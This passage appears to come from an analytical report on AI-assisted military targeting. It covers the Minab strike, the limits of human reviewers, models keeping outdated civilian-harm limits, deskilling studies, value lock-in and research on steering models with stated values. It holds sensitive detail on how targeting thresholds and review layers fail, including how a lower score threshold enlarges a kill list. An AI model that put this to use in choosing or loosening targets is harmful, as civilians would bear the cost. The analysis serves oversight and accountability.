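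The experiment could not measure errors of omission, and the failure in Minab seems to have been mainly of that kind. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Central Command's staff took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the intelligence was sound.

Operators may also have less influence than the debate assumes. The Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target has become the standard example of automation bias in war. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think accounts of operators having only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, better training for operators would have changed little, because their commanders had decided to accept more errors.

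### Analysts, lawyers and commanders

An analyst with raw intelligence has the best chance of finding a stale record or a misread building. The 2019 note shows that finding the mistake isn't enough if the discovery stays in a separate system. According to Albergotti, nobody made the same discovery later because reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with current ones. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout the process.

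Several reviewers reading the same file give much less protection than their number suggests. Suppose each of n reviewers looks at evidence outside the file with probability r, and notices the mistake with probability d when he looks. The chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − r·d)ⁿ.

If five reviewers each look outside the file half the time, and notice the mistake nine times out of ten when they do, the chance that all five miss it is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If they are so rushed that each looks outside the file only one time in 50, the chance is 0.982⁵, or about 91%. A single reviewer who always looked would miss the mistake only 10% of the time. The group's real chance of missing it is higher than these figures, because the formula treats the reviewers as independent, and someone who sees four earlier approvals has less reason to look.

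Military lawyers are the people most likely to know that the rules have changed, so they are a natural safeguard against a model that still applies the old ones. But they usually have to rely on the facts in the file. A lawyer who read that the Minab site was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility would easily have judged it a lawful target.

Lawyers also review only the proposals that reach them. In the earlier example, where the limit fell from five expected civilian deaths to two, the old model marked as routine 150 proposals that should have gone to a higher command. If the higher command's lawyers see only what the model refers upwards, they never see those 150. To check whether the model is following the new rule, a lawyer has to ask for a sample of the cases it marked as routine.

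The commander can refuse any strike or order his staff to stop using the system, but the information he gets every day rarely gives him a reason to. According to 72news.ru, the Pentagon reported on the Iran war mostly in figures, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks. That count would be the same if many of the targets were the wrong ones. A commander could ask how many proposals his staff rejected and why. If a staff that used to reject one proposal in ten now rejects one in 200, either the proposals have become much better or the staff has stopped checking them.

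### Staff outside the chain of approval

Civilian-protection staff start from where people live and work, so they can catch mistakes that pass from one reviewer to the next in a target file. But they could not have examined everything on the first day in Iran. If each of the 1,000 targets took one hour, Central Command's old team of ten would have needed 100 hours per person, and the one remaining member would have needed 1,000. The larger team would have had to choose, perhaps starting with targets in built-up areas that had old records, which would have included Minab. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has told Congress that the command is focusing on improving its work on civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject.

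The Pentagon also has an Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to find out whether systems work in realistic conditions. It oversees the armed services' trials and reports to the defence secretary and Congress, but doesn't decide whether a system goes into use. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In his memo he called some of its functions redundant, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

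Hegseth was right that the services run their own tests, but those testers belong to the organisations that want the equipment, which is why Congress set up a separate office. Even at full size, that office would have had trouble noticing that a model had gone out of date, because it does most of its work before a system enters service. A smaller office is less able to retest a system after the enemy, the terrain or the rules have changed.

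Developers know which version of a model is running and can compare it with earlier ones. They usually don't have strike results or the secret orders that set the current standard, so they have little way of noticing that a model's standard is out of date. Palantir is closer to its customer than most developers. Several former senior US military officials work for the company, and some of them have high-level clearances and keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters in Florida.

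Before the strike, some planners thought the software checked the data, while Palantir regarded the data as the government's job. Existing warnings were easy to ignore. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function should help with outdated records, but it would not reveal that a model was applying an old civilian-harm limit unless someone also gave the software the new limit.

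### After the strike

The army that carried out a strike is usually the first to have evidence of what it hit, but it may not examine that evidence. The New York Times investigation of Israel's loosened rules found that the military routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes in Gaza and ignored warnings about its methods from its own ranks and from senior American officers. The people who gave those warnings noticed the problem while the methods were still in use, but they couldn't make the army change them.

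+972's sources said that after strikes on junior militants picked with the help of AI, the army had dropped its usual check of who had died, because the check took time. They said officers sometimes didn't know whether the intended target was among the dead. If this disputed account is accurate, the army lost evidence that could have shown when the model was wrong about the targets it had the largest part in choosing.

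Outside investigators can check a target without relying on the army's file. They can visit the site, as Azmat Khan did in Iraq and Syria, or interview survivors, as Drop Site's reporters did in Minab. In the spring, Human Rights Watch concluded from public satellite images that a physical barrier had separated the school from the base for about ten years. But outsiders arrive after people have died, and they can't see what a model recommended or why. They can show that a target was wrong, but they can't tell whether an outdated record or a bad score caused the error.

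Congress can demand the internal documents, but its members have had trouble even seeing the war first-hand. According to 72news.ru, Hegseth said in a memo of 3 March that congressional delegations would get no support in Central Command's area without his personal approval. The Pentagon refused a request by Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, to visit the command's base in Qatar, and a request by Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, to visit bases.

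### Whether a person in the loop is enough

The usual answer to worries about these systems is that a human makes the final decision. Cooper has said that people, not software, decide what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. If he is right, as he may well be, this shows that a human decision can be a weak safeguard, because the people who approved the strike had the same wrong description of the site.

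People have stopped wrong decisions, though. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The military lawyer who stopped the shot at Mullah Omar's car in 2001 had asked who else was in it. Both had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the system, and both were in a position to act on it, because Petrov's superiors and the crew were waiting for their judgment.

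The 2019 analyst also had an independent reason for doubt, and so, presumably, did the Israeli officers who warned about their army's methods. Neither the analyst nor the officers took part in the decision to strike. So the evidence shows that people can notice a problem, but those who do are often not in a position to stop an attack.

Human judgment can also add mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Letting people overrule the machine helps only when they have better information or more time than it does.

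An outdated civilian-harm standard is harder for reviewers to spot than a misidentified building, because the model's recommendations will look like the decisions they made last year. Some reviewers will also have worked with the model for so long that they are out of practice at judging cases without it.

An assessor can test the people as well as the model. Airport security services, for example, use software that adds images of fake weapons to X-ray screens to see whether staff spot them. Similarly, a military staff could work through a realistic exercise with 50 files containing planted faults, such as a school listed as a barracks, or a strike that the model classifies as routine under last year's civilian-harm limit. The assessor would record who stopped each file, how long it took, and what information they used.

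If the staff stopped 40 of the 50, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 70% and 90%. Separate results for each type of fault would be more useful than the overall rate, because a staff that catches every misread lorry but none of the cases above the new civilian-harm limit has good operators and nobody checking the standard. The exercise should run at wartime speed, since a team that catches the school with an hour per file may miss it with four minutes.

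## Deciding whether the model should follow a changed standard

Once an assessor has shown that a model still applies last year's limit on civilian harm, someone must decide what the model should do. If the army has lowered its limit, few people would defend keeping the old one, because the model would go on approving strikes that the army now wants a higher command to see. The choice is harder if the limit has gone up. Some people think the model must apply the new limit, because that is the one commanders and governments answer for. Others would keep the old limit as a safeguard against decisions made in fear or anger. A third view is that neither choice will keep the model right for long unless officers keep making and defending judgments about civilian harm themselves, because new labels can come only from those judgments.

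### Applying the standard now in force

The case for following the current standard rests on responsibility. The law holds the commander responsible for the strike, and a government answers to voters, allies and courts for the rules it gives him. If the model applies a different rule, he is responsible for decisions he didn't shape. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a machine can take over only the functional part of a human role. An army can redistribute the responsibility among its people but can't get rid of it. On this view, a commander who knowingly uses an out-of-date model has adopted its rule.

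Israel's order of 7 October 2023, which loosened its limits within hours of an attack, is a hard case for this position. A program that had to apply the standard in force would have applied the new limits to every file that afternoon. People carry out such an order unevenly. Suppose 40 officers review files, and for a week ten of them keep referring strikes above the old limit because the new one seems wrong to them. About a quarter of the strikes above the old limit would then get a second review that no rule requires. If all 40 rely on a program that applies the new limit, those referrals may stop.

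A targeting model can't learn an order like this on the day it is issued, because nobody has decided any cases under it yet. Someone has to enter the new limit by hand, which at least records who made the change and when. If engineers instead retrain the model every week on the latest approvals, it will also pick up changes that nobody ordered, such as an angry staff refusing less often than before. "The standard in force" should therefore mean a signed order rather than whatever the staff did last week.

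Even a signed order may not reflect a considered change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes in values that people would endorse after reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. It points out that a record of choices doesn't show which occurred. Someone who puts career before family leaves the same record whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Similarly, a civilian-harm limit that rises from five to 20 looks the same whether the generals had reassessed the value of the targets or were frightened. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to work with representations of values that include the reasons behind them, though they concede that this is still mostly theoretical.

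An army can apply the distinction without new software if whoever signs the order writes down the reason for it and a date to review it. If the reason is that enemy fighters have become more dangerous, other people can check whether that is true. Israel halved its limit for strikes on low-ranking militants about a month after setting it. It may have decided on reflection that the first figure was too high, or the fighting may simply have changed.

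### Keeping a rule from calmer times

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written around 2010 by the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin, makes the best-known argument for machines that don't share their users' emotions. Arkin argued that armed robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers, though not perfectly. Engineers can build a machine without anger or fear, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. It could also watch the people it works with and report violations, and Arkin thought its presence alone might reduce them.

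Arkin relied on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels, and those who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought civilians were owed dignity and respect. These are self-reports, and the link with anger doesn't prove that anger was the cause. They also come from troops on the ground, not from staffs who approve air strikes. Still, staff officers would probably feel something similar in the hours after an attack on their own country.

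Arkin's robot would have followed constraints that engineers derived from the laws of war. A learned targeting model gets its standard from past human decisions, including those of people who were angry at the time. If engineers fitted a model to Israeli approvals from October 2023 and froze it, it would keep the looser limit long after the anger had passed. A model fitted to American strikes in Iraq in 2003 might have a cut-off of 30, and one from the early campaign against ISIS a cut-off of zero. So whether a frozen standard protects civilians depends on when engineers stopped collecting data. Arkin didn't propose a fixed rule either, since his list of unsolved problems includes how to adapt a machine's ethical constraints after a violation.

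The main objection to a frozen standard is that nobody authorised its use in place of the current one. The officers whose decisions became the training labels were judging their own cases, and most of them probably did not know that a program would learn from those decisions. Engineers who leave the model unchanged are then setting military policy, perhaps without knowing it. A strict old standard can also lead to deaths. If a crew is about to fire rockets at a town, refusing to strike the launcher protects the people near it but leaves the people in the town in danger.

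The objection is much weaker if someone with authority chooses the delay in advance. A defence ministry could order in peacetime that, after any attack, the software keeps the old limit for 30 days unless a named official raises it in writing and gives a reason. Countries similarly make parts of their constitutions hard to amend. The old limit would then apply because the government had decided it should, and the officers using the system would know about the delay.

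The effect of delaying an update depends on what the model is used to decide. A casualty limit determines who may approve a strike, so a model that keeps an old, lower limit sends some proposals to a higher command, which can still approve them. Suppose a staff handles 300 proposals a day, 15% of them fall between the old limit and the new one, and a senior officer needs 20 minutes to review each. The delay then adds 45 reviews and 15 hours of work a day, or about two officers' shifts. This seems a modest amount of work for strikes that would have needed review a week earlier. Delaying an update to a model of who counts as a target is harder to justify, because the model may miss a new kind of fighter altogether, and no higher command would correct the omission.

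An army can also run an old model without acting on its output. Staff apply the new limit and count how many of today's approvals the old model would have refused or referred. This is close to the monitoring role that Arkin imagined. If 60 of yesterday's 300 approvals would have gone to a higher command a month ago, the commander learns how far his staff's decisions have shifted. He also has to check some of the 60, because if the enemy or the battlefield has changed too, the old model will misread some of them.

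Some critics would reject Arkin's case even if his machines behaved as well as he hoped. *Robots and Respect* follows two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. It concludes that the theoretical case that weapons attacking without a human decision are evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. That conclusion doesn't cover attacks an officer decides on, so it doesn't determine which standard a model should apply to them.

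### What the law rules out

The law sets a minimum of civilian protection that applies to both the army's current standard and the older one frozen in the model. No order can make it lawful to attack civilians or to carry out a strike whose expected harm to them is plainly excessive, so the model must not follow a new standard that falls below that minimum. If the staff who produced the old labels treated people as fighters on thin evidence, the model's consistency with those labels doesn't make the strikes lawful either.

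The law gives little help in choosing a number between the clearly lawful and the clearly excessive, and the experts whom Statman and colleagues questioned disagreed too widely to settle on one. For some targets, a limit of five expected civilian deaths and a limit of 20 could both be lawful. Twenty expected deaths may be excessive for a junior militant and defensible for the commander of an army, so neither limit can replace the legal judgment about a particular strike. Choosing between the limits is largely a policy decision, which is another reason someone answerable for policy should make it openly.

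### Judgment that people have to practise

*In Bello Proportionality*, by de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, starts from the experts' disagreement and suggests viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, whereas most public discussion treats the standard as a number that a model either has or lacks. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, asks what a person of good character and sound judgment would do, where other theories look for a rule or add up harms and benefits. On this view, a proportionate decision is roughly the one a commander would make if he took civilian lives seriously and saw the situation clearly. No table could replace him, and a table of his past decisions would only record how he judged other situations.

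Wood and Rebera apply the same tradition to military AI. They argue that practical judgment comes from habit and experience and that nobody can write it down completely. In one of their examples, an enemy soldier is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A system trained to find lawful targets would correctly identify him as one, but a person might see a reason to hold fire. They reason that if people could codify such judgment, engineers would probably already have built it into the machine.

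That argument is weaker against a learned model, which doesn't need a written rule. Given enough cases in which commanders held fire, a model might learn the pattern without anyone stating it. But people have to decide the first of those cases. When a new weapon, a new kind of enemy or a new limit arrives, the model can only extrapolate from old cases, so somebody has to judge the new ones without precedent. Engineers can check the label "tank" by inspecting the vehicle, but for "excessive" they have only people's considered judgment. The quality of the next model therefore depends on whether anyone can still make that judgment well.

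Appealing to virtue ethics doesn't remove the disagreement that prompted the appeal. In the experiment, officers with combat experience answered much like those without it, which is some evidence against the view that experience brings commanders closer to the right answer. A defender of virtue ethics could fairly reply that filling in a number on a questionnaire is a poor test of judgment about a real case, but this leaves open whether wise commanders would agree with one another. *Virtues and Rules in War* reports that some scholars argue that because drones and autonomous weapons let fighters kill without risk to themselves, the ethics of war should rely less on virtues such as courage and more on rules.

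Wood and Rebera also describe judgment as a limited supply that fatigue and stress drain and rest restores. They advise against using an opaque system by default, but think a commander should consider one when she would otherwise run out of the judgment she needs for the decisions ahead. For instance, she could let software intercept incoming missiles while she handles everything else. This is sensible advice for a short period of strain, but over several years, handing over decisions deprives her of the practice that builds judgment. A young officer who has only ever approved a model's suggestions may not have developed much judgment.

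### Whether the skill fades

The evidence of lost skill that people cite most often comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported on Polish clinics that had introduced software that highlights possible growths. When experienced doctors worked without the software, their detection rate was 28.4% before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study.

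A Norwegian trial has since tested the same question differently. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. These are the results for the experienced doctors:

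| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Detection before any use of the software | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Unaided detection afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds of detection, after compared with before | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Range of uncertainty | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.12 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that detection fell, but the Norwegian range includes 1, so the small drop could be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the software (39.5% against 31.9%) but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. The trial doesn't rule out harm, because the bottom of its range allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Each doctor did only 69 to 312 examinations with the software, which may be too few to lose a habit.

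The Polish result also has weaknesses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections, including differences between the patients examined before and after. The study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had lost skill. An editorial on another colonoscopy study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Together, the colonoscopy studies show that skill might fade but give no reliable estimate of how fast.

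Experiments on reasoning point more consistently towards a loss, but they cover short periods. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. More usefully, it reports that later performance was more closely related to how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of several studies in which people did better with generative AI and then no better, or worse, when they lost access to it.

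None of this evidence comes from targeting. If any army has measured how well its officers judge strikes after years of working with a model, the result doesn't seem to be public. A decline in their judgment would also be harder to detect than a decline in doctors' skill. A clinic can see its detection rate fall because a laboratory can confirm which growths were adenomas, but no test can confirm that four expected deaths were excessive. Staff who had lost the ability to judge this could keep approving files at their usual speed. Withdrawing the model might not restore that ability at once, since *AI Debris* (2026) warns that removing a system doesn't bring back the human capacity it displaced.

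People also drift from their standards and forget what they learned when no software is involved. Keswani and colleagues found that people reversed themselves within days on the same moral question about kidney patients. In the survey Arkin cites, just under 10% of soldiers and marines said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. About three in ten said they had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond, despite their training. Officers also rotate, and what they learned often leaves with them. A model therefore has to be compared with staffs as they are, and on some days a consistent old model will be better than a tired staff.

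But staffs don't all drift the same way at the same time. When one headquarters loosens its standard and another doesn't, an inspector can ask about the difference. If every headquarters trusts the same model, their standards will all change together or all stay the same. Officers can also explain a decision to a colleague who disagrees, and a written explanation remains available after they leave. These are reasons to have officers decide some files and record why before they see the model's output, even where the model is usually right.

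### A mathematical model of norms that change alongside AI

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied what happens when people and their AI assistants learn from each other while circumstances change. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind, and they had personal assistants in mind, not weapons. Their model has three moving parts. V is what a person currently values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the set of values that would suit present circumstances best. At each step the assistant updates its picture with a running average:

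M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t).

A small λ means that old values linger in the average. Leaving out the influence of other people and a little random variation, the person's values then change by

α · (M − V) + w · (E − V).

The first term pulls the person towards the assistant's picture of the past, with strength α. The second is the person's own learning from circumstances, at rate w. If E drifts steadily at speed v, the person ends up trailing behind it by

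v · (α + λ) / (λ · w).

With their default settings (w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 a step), the equations give these results for one person and one assistant:

| Assistant | Gap behind a steady drift | Steps to close half of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 14 |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| α = 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 0.24 | 80 |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.01 | 0.44 | 103 |

An assistant with the default settings doubles the person's lag, and one that updates ten times more slowly multiplies the original lag by eleven. Tomašev and colleagues call the result value lock-in, meaning that earlier values persist after circumstances have changed. A frozen targeting model is the extreme case because it never updates (λ = 0). With α = 0.1, a person's values then settle a third of the way from the old standard to the new one.

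People may not notice, because in this model they stop using an assistant only when it disagrees with them. The probability of use is exp(−γ · d²), where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's representation of them, and γ is 5 by default. Distance from E doesn't affect this probability. If the person and the assistant are wrong together, use stays high, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In one simulation they shifted E suddenly and followed two populations for 150 steps. The population weakly influenced by its assistants recovered quickly, while the strongly influenced one stayed far from the new optimum and kept using its assistants. An officer who has absorbed a model's limit and therefore finds the model reliable would be in the same position.

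The same formula shows a weakness in freezing the model's standard to restrain officers. Suppose an order moves the officers' standard 0.8 away from the model's in a single day. The probability that they use the model falls to exp(−3.2), or about 4%, so they would abandon the old rule just when it was supposed to hold them back. Officers who are required to use the system can still override it.

Institutions can slow down as well. Tomašev and colleagues add a version in which E itself moves towards what people currently value, as it might if an army revised its manual to match what its staffs were doing. If that pull is as strong as the person's own learning, E moves at half its natural speed without assistants and at a third with the default ones. They propose an assistant that reduces its influence and updates faster when the person falls behind. The assistant would need a measure of how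 far behind the person is, and they admit that in practice someone would have to find a substitute for that measure.

The results describe a mechanism but don't estimate its size, because nobody has fitted the settings to data on real users. Some of the conclusion also follows from the assumption that the assistant knows only the person's past and nothing about E, so it can slow the person down but never teach him anything. A targeting model that also learned from confirmed errors could do better.

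When a standard has been loosened, the most important assumption is that E is always the right value to move towards. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a strong pull towards earlier values could protect people if the change is harmful, such as the erosion of human rights. In targeting, E would be the limit an army ought to have, which its records can't show. An officer who went on referring strikes above five deaths after the order of 7 October was slow to adapt if E is the limit in that order, but was one of the few who kept to the right limit if E is the one from the day before.

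## Correcting an outdated model, or withdrawing it

Once an army has decided which standard its model should follow, engineers can retrain the model on new cases, move the limit on civilian harm out of the model so that someone can set it by hand, or switch to a model that takes written instructions about what to value. The army can also restrict the model to conditions in which it has been tested, or stop using it. None of these steps corrects an outdated database record, which requires a new entry.

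### Retraining on new cases

Retraining is well suited to a change of battlefield because people can label new pictures quickly and agree on the answers, as Maven's suppliers did in 2022. Against an enemy who adapts, retraining works until the enemy changes again, and it can cause the model to flag civilians who behave the way the fighters now do.

When the standard changes, engineers have very little to train on, because the only useful labels are decisions that officers have made under the new rule. Suppose an archive holds 3,000 files with an estimate of three to five civilian deaths, all labeled "routine", and the limit for routine approval then falls from five to two. Over the next month, the staff handles 150 proposals in that range and refers them all to a higher command. If the engineers add these to the archive and retrain, 3,000 of the 3,150 files in the range will still be labeled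 "routine", and the new model will give such proposals a score of about 0.95 for "routine". At that rate, the new decisions would take 20 months to match the old ones in number.

Engineers can shorten this delay, but the methods have drawbacks. They can count each new file 20 times, but then one officer's mistake also counts 20 times. They can delete the 3,000 old files, which leaves only 150 examples for the range where the rule changed. Or they can relabel the old files. If the change is a new numerical limit, a program can do that overnight, because each file already contains the estimate to compare with it. If the change is a new definition of a civilian, someone has to reread all 3,000 files, which takes 1,500 hours at half an hour each. With any of these methods, the new decisions are good labels only if they are independent checks.

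Training on new cases changes the same weights that hold what the model learned earlier, so a model trained further on new cases alone can get worse at the old ones. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting. An overall score may not show it. Suppose a test set has 900 summer pictures and 100 winter ones. The old version gets 810 of the summer pictures and 40 of the winter ones right, or 85% overall. The retrained version gets 765 and 90 right, or 85.5%. The overall score has gone up, although the model makes 45 more mistakes on summer pictures. An army fighting in January may accept that, but it shouldn't be using the same version in June. Engineers can limit the damage by mixing old pictures into the new training data, and they should report accuracy for each season separately. No military seems to have published how long it takes to retrain a targeting model or how much accuracy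 is lost.

### Setting the limit outside the model

Much of this trouble comes from fitting one model to both the facts and the rule. Engineers can instead train a model to estimate only the expected number of civilian deaths, and have ordinary software compare the estimate with a limit that a commander enters. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, when the commander lowers the limit from five to two, the 150 with estimates of three to five immediately go to a higher command, with no new labels.

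Emergency medicine provides a recent test of this separation. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, started from an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had failed to send many patients with life-threatening conditions to hospital. Using written cases, they asked language models two questions in separate sessions: how likely is it that this patient needs emergency care, and what should the patient do? If a missed emergency costs C_miss and an unnecessary visit costs C_visit, the cheapest policy is to refer every patient whose probability is above

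t = C_visit / (C_visit + C_miss).

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold t is 1/11, or about 9%. The same calculation in reverse lets us infer from a model's referrals how much worse it in effect treats a missed emergency than an unnecessary visit.

The models were good at telling urgent cases from others, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency between 95% and 99% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of the emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary visits. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from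 the service's implicit priorities rather than poor medical knowledge. They couldn't test the service itself, and only 64 of the 576 cases in this analysis were emergencies.

The same arithmetic makes a threshold for attacking people easier to judge. Suppose that killing a civilian is *k* times as bad as letting a fighter go. Attacking is then the less bad choice only if the probability that the person is a fighter exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 91% for k = 10 and 99% for k = 100. In the earlier example, lowering a threshold from 80 to 60 added 10,000 people to a list, 60% of them operatives. An army that attacks everyone in that group acts as if killing a civilian were at most 1.5 times as bad as missing a fighter (0.6 ÷ 0.4). The law doesn't let a commander use such a ratio to satisfy the rule of distinction. But few commanders would sign an order that stated a ratio of 1.5, and lowering the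 threshold may not require a signature.

A threshold chosen this way works only while a given probability from the model corresponds to the same actual risk. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated. They suggest choosing the threshold from a modest sample of locally reviewed cases, and choosing it again if the link between estimated risk and outcome changes. A new battlefield or an adapting enemy would probably change that link, and adjusting the threshold would not repair the model in either case.

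A visible limit also fails when the army changes who it counts as a civilian. Suppose the earlier house holds one known civilian and four unidentified men, and another house holds only one known civilian. A model trained on files that left unidentified men out of the count predicts one civilian death for both. If the army then adopts a presumption that unidentified people are civilians, the correct figures are five and one. With a limit of two, only the first strike should go to a higher command. But because the model's estimates still leave out the unidentified men, a limit of zero refers both strikes and any higher limit refers neither.

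Engineers can reduce this problem by having the model report known civilians, *K*, and unidentified people, *U*, separately. The software then computes

expected harm = K + d · U,

where *d* is the share of unidentified people to count as civilians. The old practice was d = 0 and the presumption makes it d = 1, so the treatment of doubt becomes a second visible number. This requires training files that recorded the unidentified people, and many files may hold only a total. A new definition of "civilian" causes the same difficulty. If the army decides that a police clerk is no longer a target, a model that learned one category called "operative" can't pick out the clerks. And since Balagopalan and colleagues found that factual labels combined with a rule gave different verdicts from people judging the whole case, the assembled system still needs testing against officers' own decisions.

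### Steering a model with stated values

Written instructions might handle changes of meaning that a single number can't. An officer could tell a language model to treat anyone unidentified as a civilian, and the model could take the four men into account at once if the file mentions them. Much of the research on this kind of steering comes from In the Moment, a programme run by the Pentagon's DARPA. The programme deals with battlefield triage (deciding which casualties to treat first), not targeting.

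The programme began in about 2023. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states its hypothesis that people will be more willing to delegate hard decisions to an algorithm they can align with their own way of deciding. DARPA chose triage because experts disagree about it, so there is no agreed set of right answers to train on. HSToday reported that the programme's manager, Matt Turek, expected to need methods that don't rely mainly on training data, "as those approaches can be notoriously brittle". If the technology works, DARPA (2023) intends the framework to inform future operational systems.

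Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios for this research. Each scenario tests one of six attributes, chosen from earlier research and interviews with triage experts:

| Attribute | What a person with a high value does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Keeps to the rule even when that seems wasteful | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats patients alike whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
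| Risk aversion | Prefers a more certain outcome, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

The person who wrote the scenario labeled the possible answers as expressing a high or a low value of the attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. An answer is therefore correct if the researchers thought it matched the requested value, whether or not it saves more patients. Because the researchers ask for both the high and the low value, a model that ignores the request scores about 50%.

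Hu and colleagues steered a model by describing the attribute and the wanted value in its standing instructions. They got better results by asking the same question ten times, with the instructions requesting the wanted value in five runs and the opposite value in the other five. Each answer counted as a vote for the option chosen in the first five runs and against it in the others.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a user pick a model and a value and compare the answers side by side. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. With no instructions about values, the model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When instructed to value moral desert highly, it treats the other person first. The user can read the model's stated reason, but nobody can be sure that it describes how the model reached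 its answer.

ALIGN also tests models outside triage by asking them to answer opinion polls as people from a given region, income group or education level would. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried steering on everyday moral questions and on preferences between chatbot answers. They had the model score each answer on every attribute, and ordinary software then picked the answer closest to the requested values. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a corrected set of 200 triage scenarios because they had found frequent labelling errors in the original 62.

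| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, 62 scenarios, best model (Hu and colleagues) | 49–51% | 83–86% |
| Triage, 62 scenarios, four general models (Ravichandran and colleagues) | 49–50% | 66–75% |
| Triage, 200 corrected scenarios, best result (Chen and colleagues) | 55% | 79% |
| Opinion polls, four models (Ravichandran and colleagues) | 47–59% | 49–59% |
| Moral questions (Adams and colleagues) | about chance | 55–59% |
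| Preferences between chatbot answers (Adams and colleagues) | about chance | 55–68% |

Steering worked moderately well in triage and much less well elsewhere, and even the triage figures come from few cases. Protocol focus had only three scenarios, each run for a high and a low value, so one answer moves the score by 17 points.

The models also followed some requests better than others. In the corrected triage set, the best system matched a "high" request 90.5% of the time and a "low" one 68% of the time. On the chatbot preferences, simple instructions did no better than guessing when they specified all five attributes at once. A targeting instruction would nearly always involve several values, such as protecting civilians, protecting one's own troops and keeping to the written limit.

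Models also differ in how closely they follow an instruction. Yamin and colleagues compared the cost ratio they had asked for with the one the model then applied. GPT-5.4 followed the request closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini barely moved when it answered without reasoning first. An assessor can run the same check on a targeting model by stating limits of two, five, ten and 20 civilian deaths and finding the limit the model applies each time. If a request for two produces a limit of four, the instruction has only partly worked.

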